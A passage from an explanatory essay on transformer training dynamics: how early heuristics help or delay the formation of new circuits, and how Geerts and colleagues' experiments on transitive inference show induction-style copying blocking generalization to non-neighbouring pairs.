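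The failures without intermediate answers are less conclusive, since those runs lasted only 10,000 steps. Wu and colleagues' model learned to trace chains of variables without intermediate answers, although the short chains in its training data may have served the same purpose. Muşat suggests that the mix of easy and hard tasks in ordinary text helps language models in the same way. A model also needs enough layers. Muşat proves, under simplifying assumptions about how information moves, that D lookups require at least log₃(2D) layers, so five lookups require at least three.

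On the other side, Edelman and colleagues found that models learned the bigram rule more slowly when the data also rewarded the unigram rule. The two-part circuit can show why both results are possible. Suppose that a heuristic already supplies 80% of the right output and stays fixed, so the loss is ½(0.2 − ab)². Alternatively, suppose that the heuristic supplies none of the output but has trained one of the parts that the new circuit needs:

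| Situation, with a and b otherwise starting at 0.01 | Time until the loss falls to 81% of its starting value |
|---|---|
| No heuristic | 3.5 |
| Heuristic supplies 80% of the output | 13.5 |
| Heuristic has already raised b to 0.5 | 0.4 |

In staircase functions and stacked heads, the early solution computes something the later one needs. The unigram rule mainly gives a competing answer, which reduces the error that would otherwise train the new circuit. A heuristic can also both help and delay the new circuit, as in Singh and colleagues' picture-labelling model, where competing strategies shared a second layer. How much it helps or delays the circuit then depends on how much of the error it removes and how much of its mechanism the circuit can use.

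### When no takeover comes

If the early solution removes all the error on the training data, nothing in training pushes the model to develop another. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an example with *transitive inference*, which means inferring "A ranks above C" from "A ranks above B" and "B ranks above C".

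Each input ranked seven pictures in a new random order, from A (highest) to G. The context gave the result for every pair of neighbours in the ranking, in both orders, and the model had to compare two pictures. In training, these two were always neighbours, so the model could copy the result from the context. Non-neighbours, such as B and D, are separating inputs because a model that had worked out the ranking would put B above D, while a model that looked for the pair in the context would not find it.

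After about 12,000 of 40,000 training iterations, the loss dropped suddenly and an induction circuit formed. The two-layer model then answered correctly for neighbouring pictures but showed no transitive inference, and adding MLPs didn't help. The model did better than chance on pairs that included A or G, but this doesn't require a ranking. A appears with only one other picture and always wins, so the model can learn that such a picture ranks higher.

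Models trained on both neighbours and non-neighbours learned to infer the order from the context, so the architecture wasn't the obstacle. Copying fails on non-neighbours, so including them in training favours a more general solution. Geerts and colleagues don't report adding these pairs after a model had come to rely on copying, so it is unclear whether such a model would learn to infer the order or remain on a plateau.

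They also got a model to make transitive inferences without training it on non-neighbours, by first training it on linear regression problems, where it had to infer a linear relationship from examples in the context. On the ranking task, this model correctly compared pictures that were far apart in the ranking, and it was more accurate the further apart they were. They found no induction circuit in it, and its attention was spread over many positions. They suggest that the regression problems taught it to represent each picture by a number. Comparing two numbers gives a consistent order for every pair, including pairs that never appeared together.

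A model that could store a single fixed ranking in its weights also learned transitive inference from training only on neighbouring pairs. Its internal vectors arranged the pairs by their distance in the ranking. So even when training covers only neighbours, whether a model generalizes to unseen pairs can depend on its initial representations and on whether it stores the ranking in its weights.
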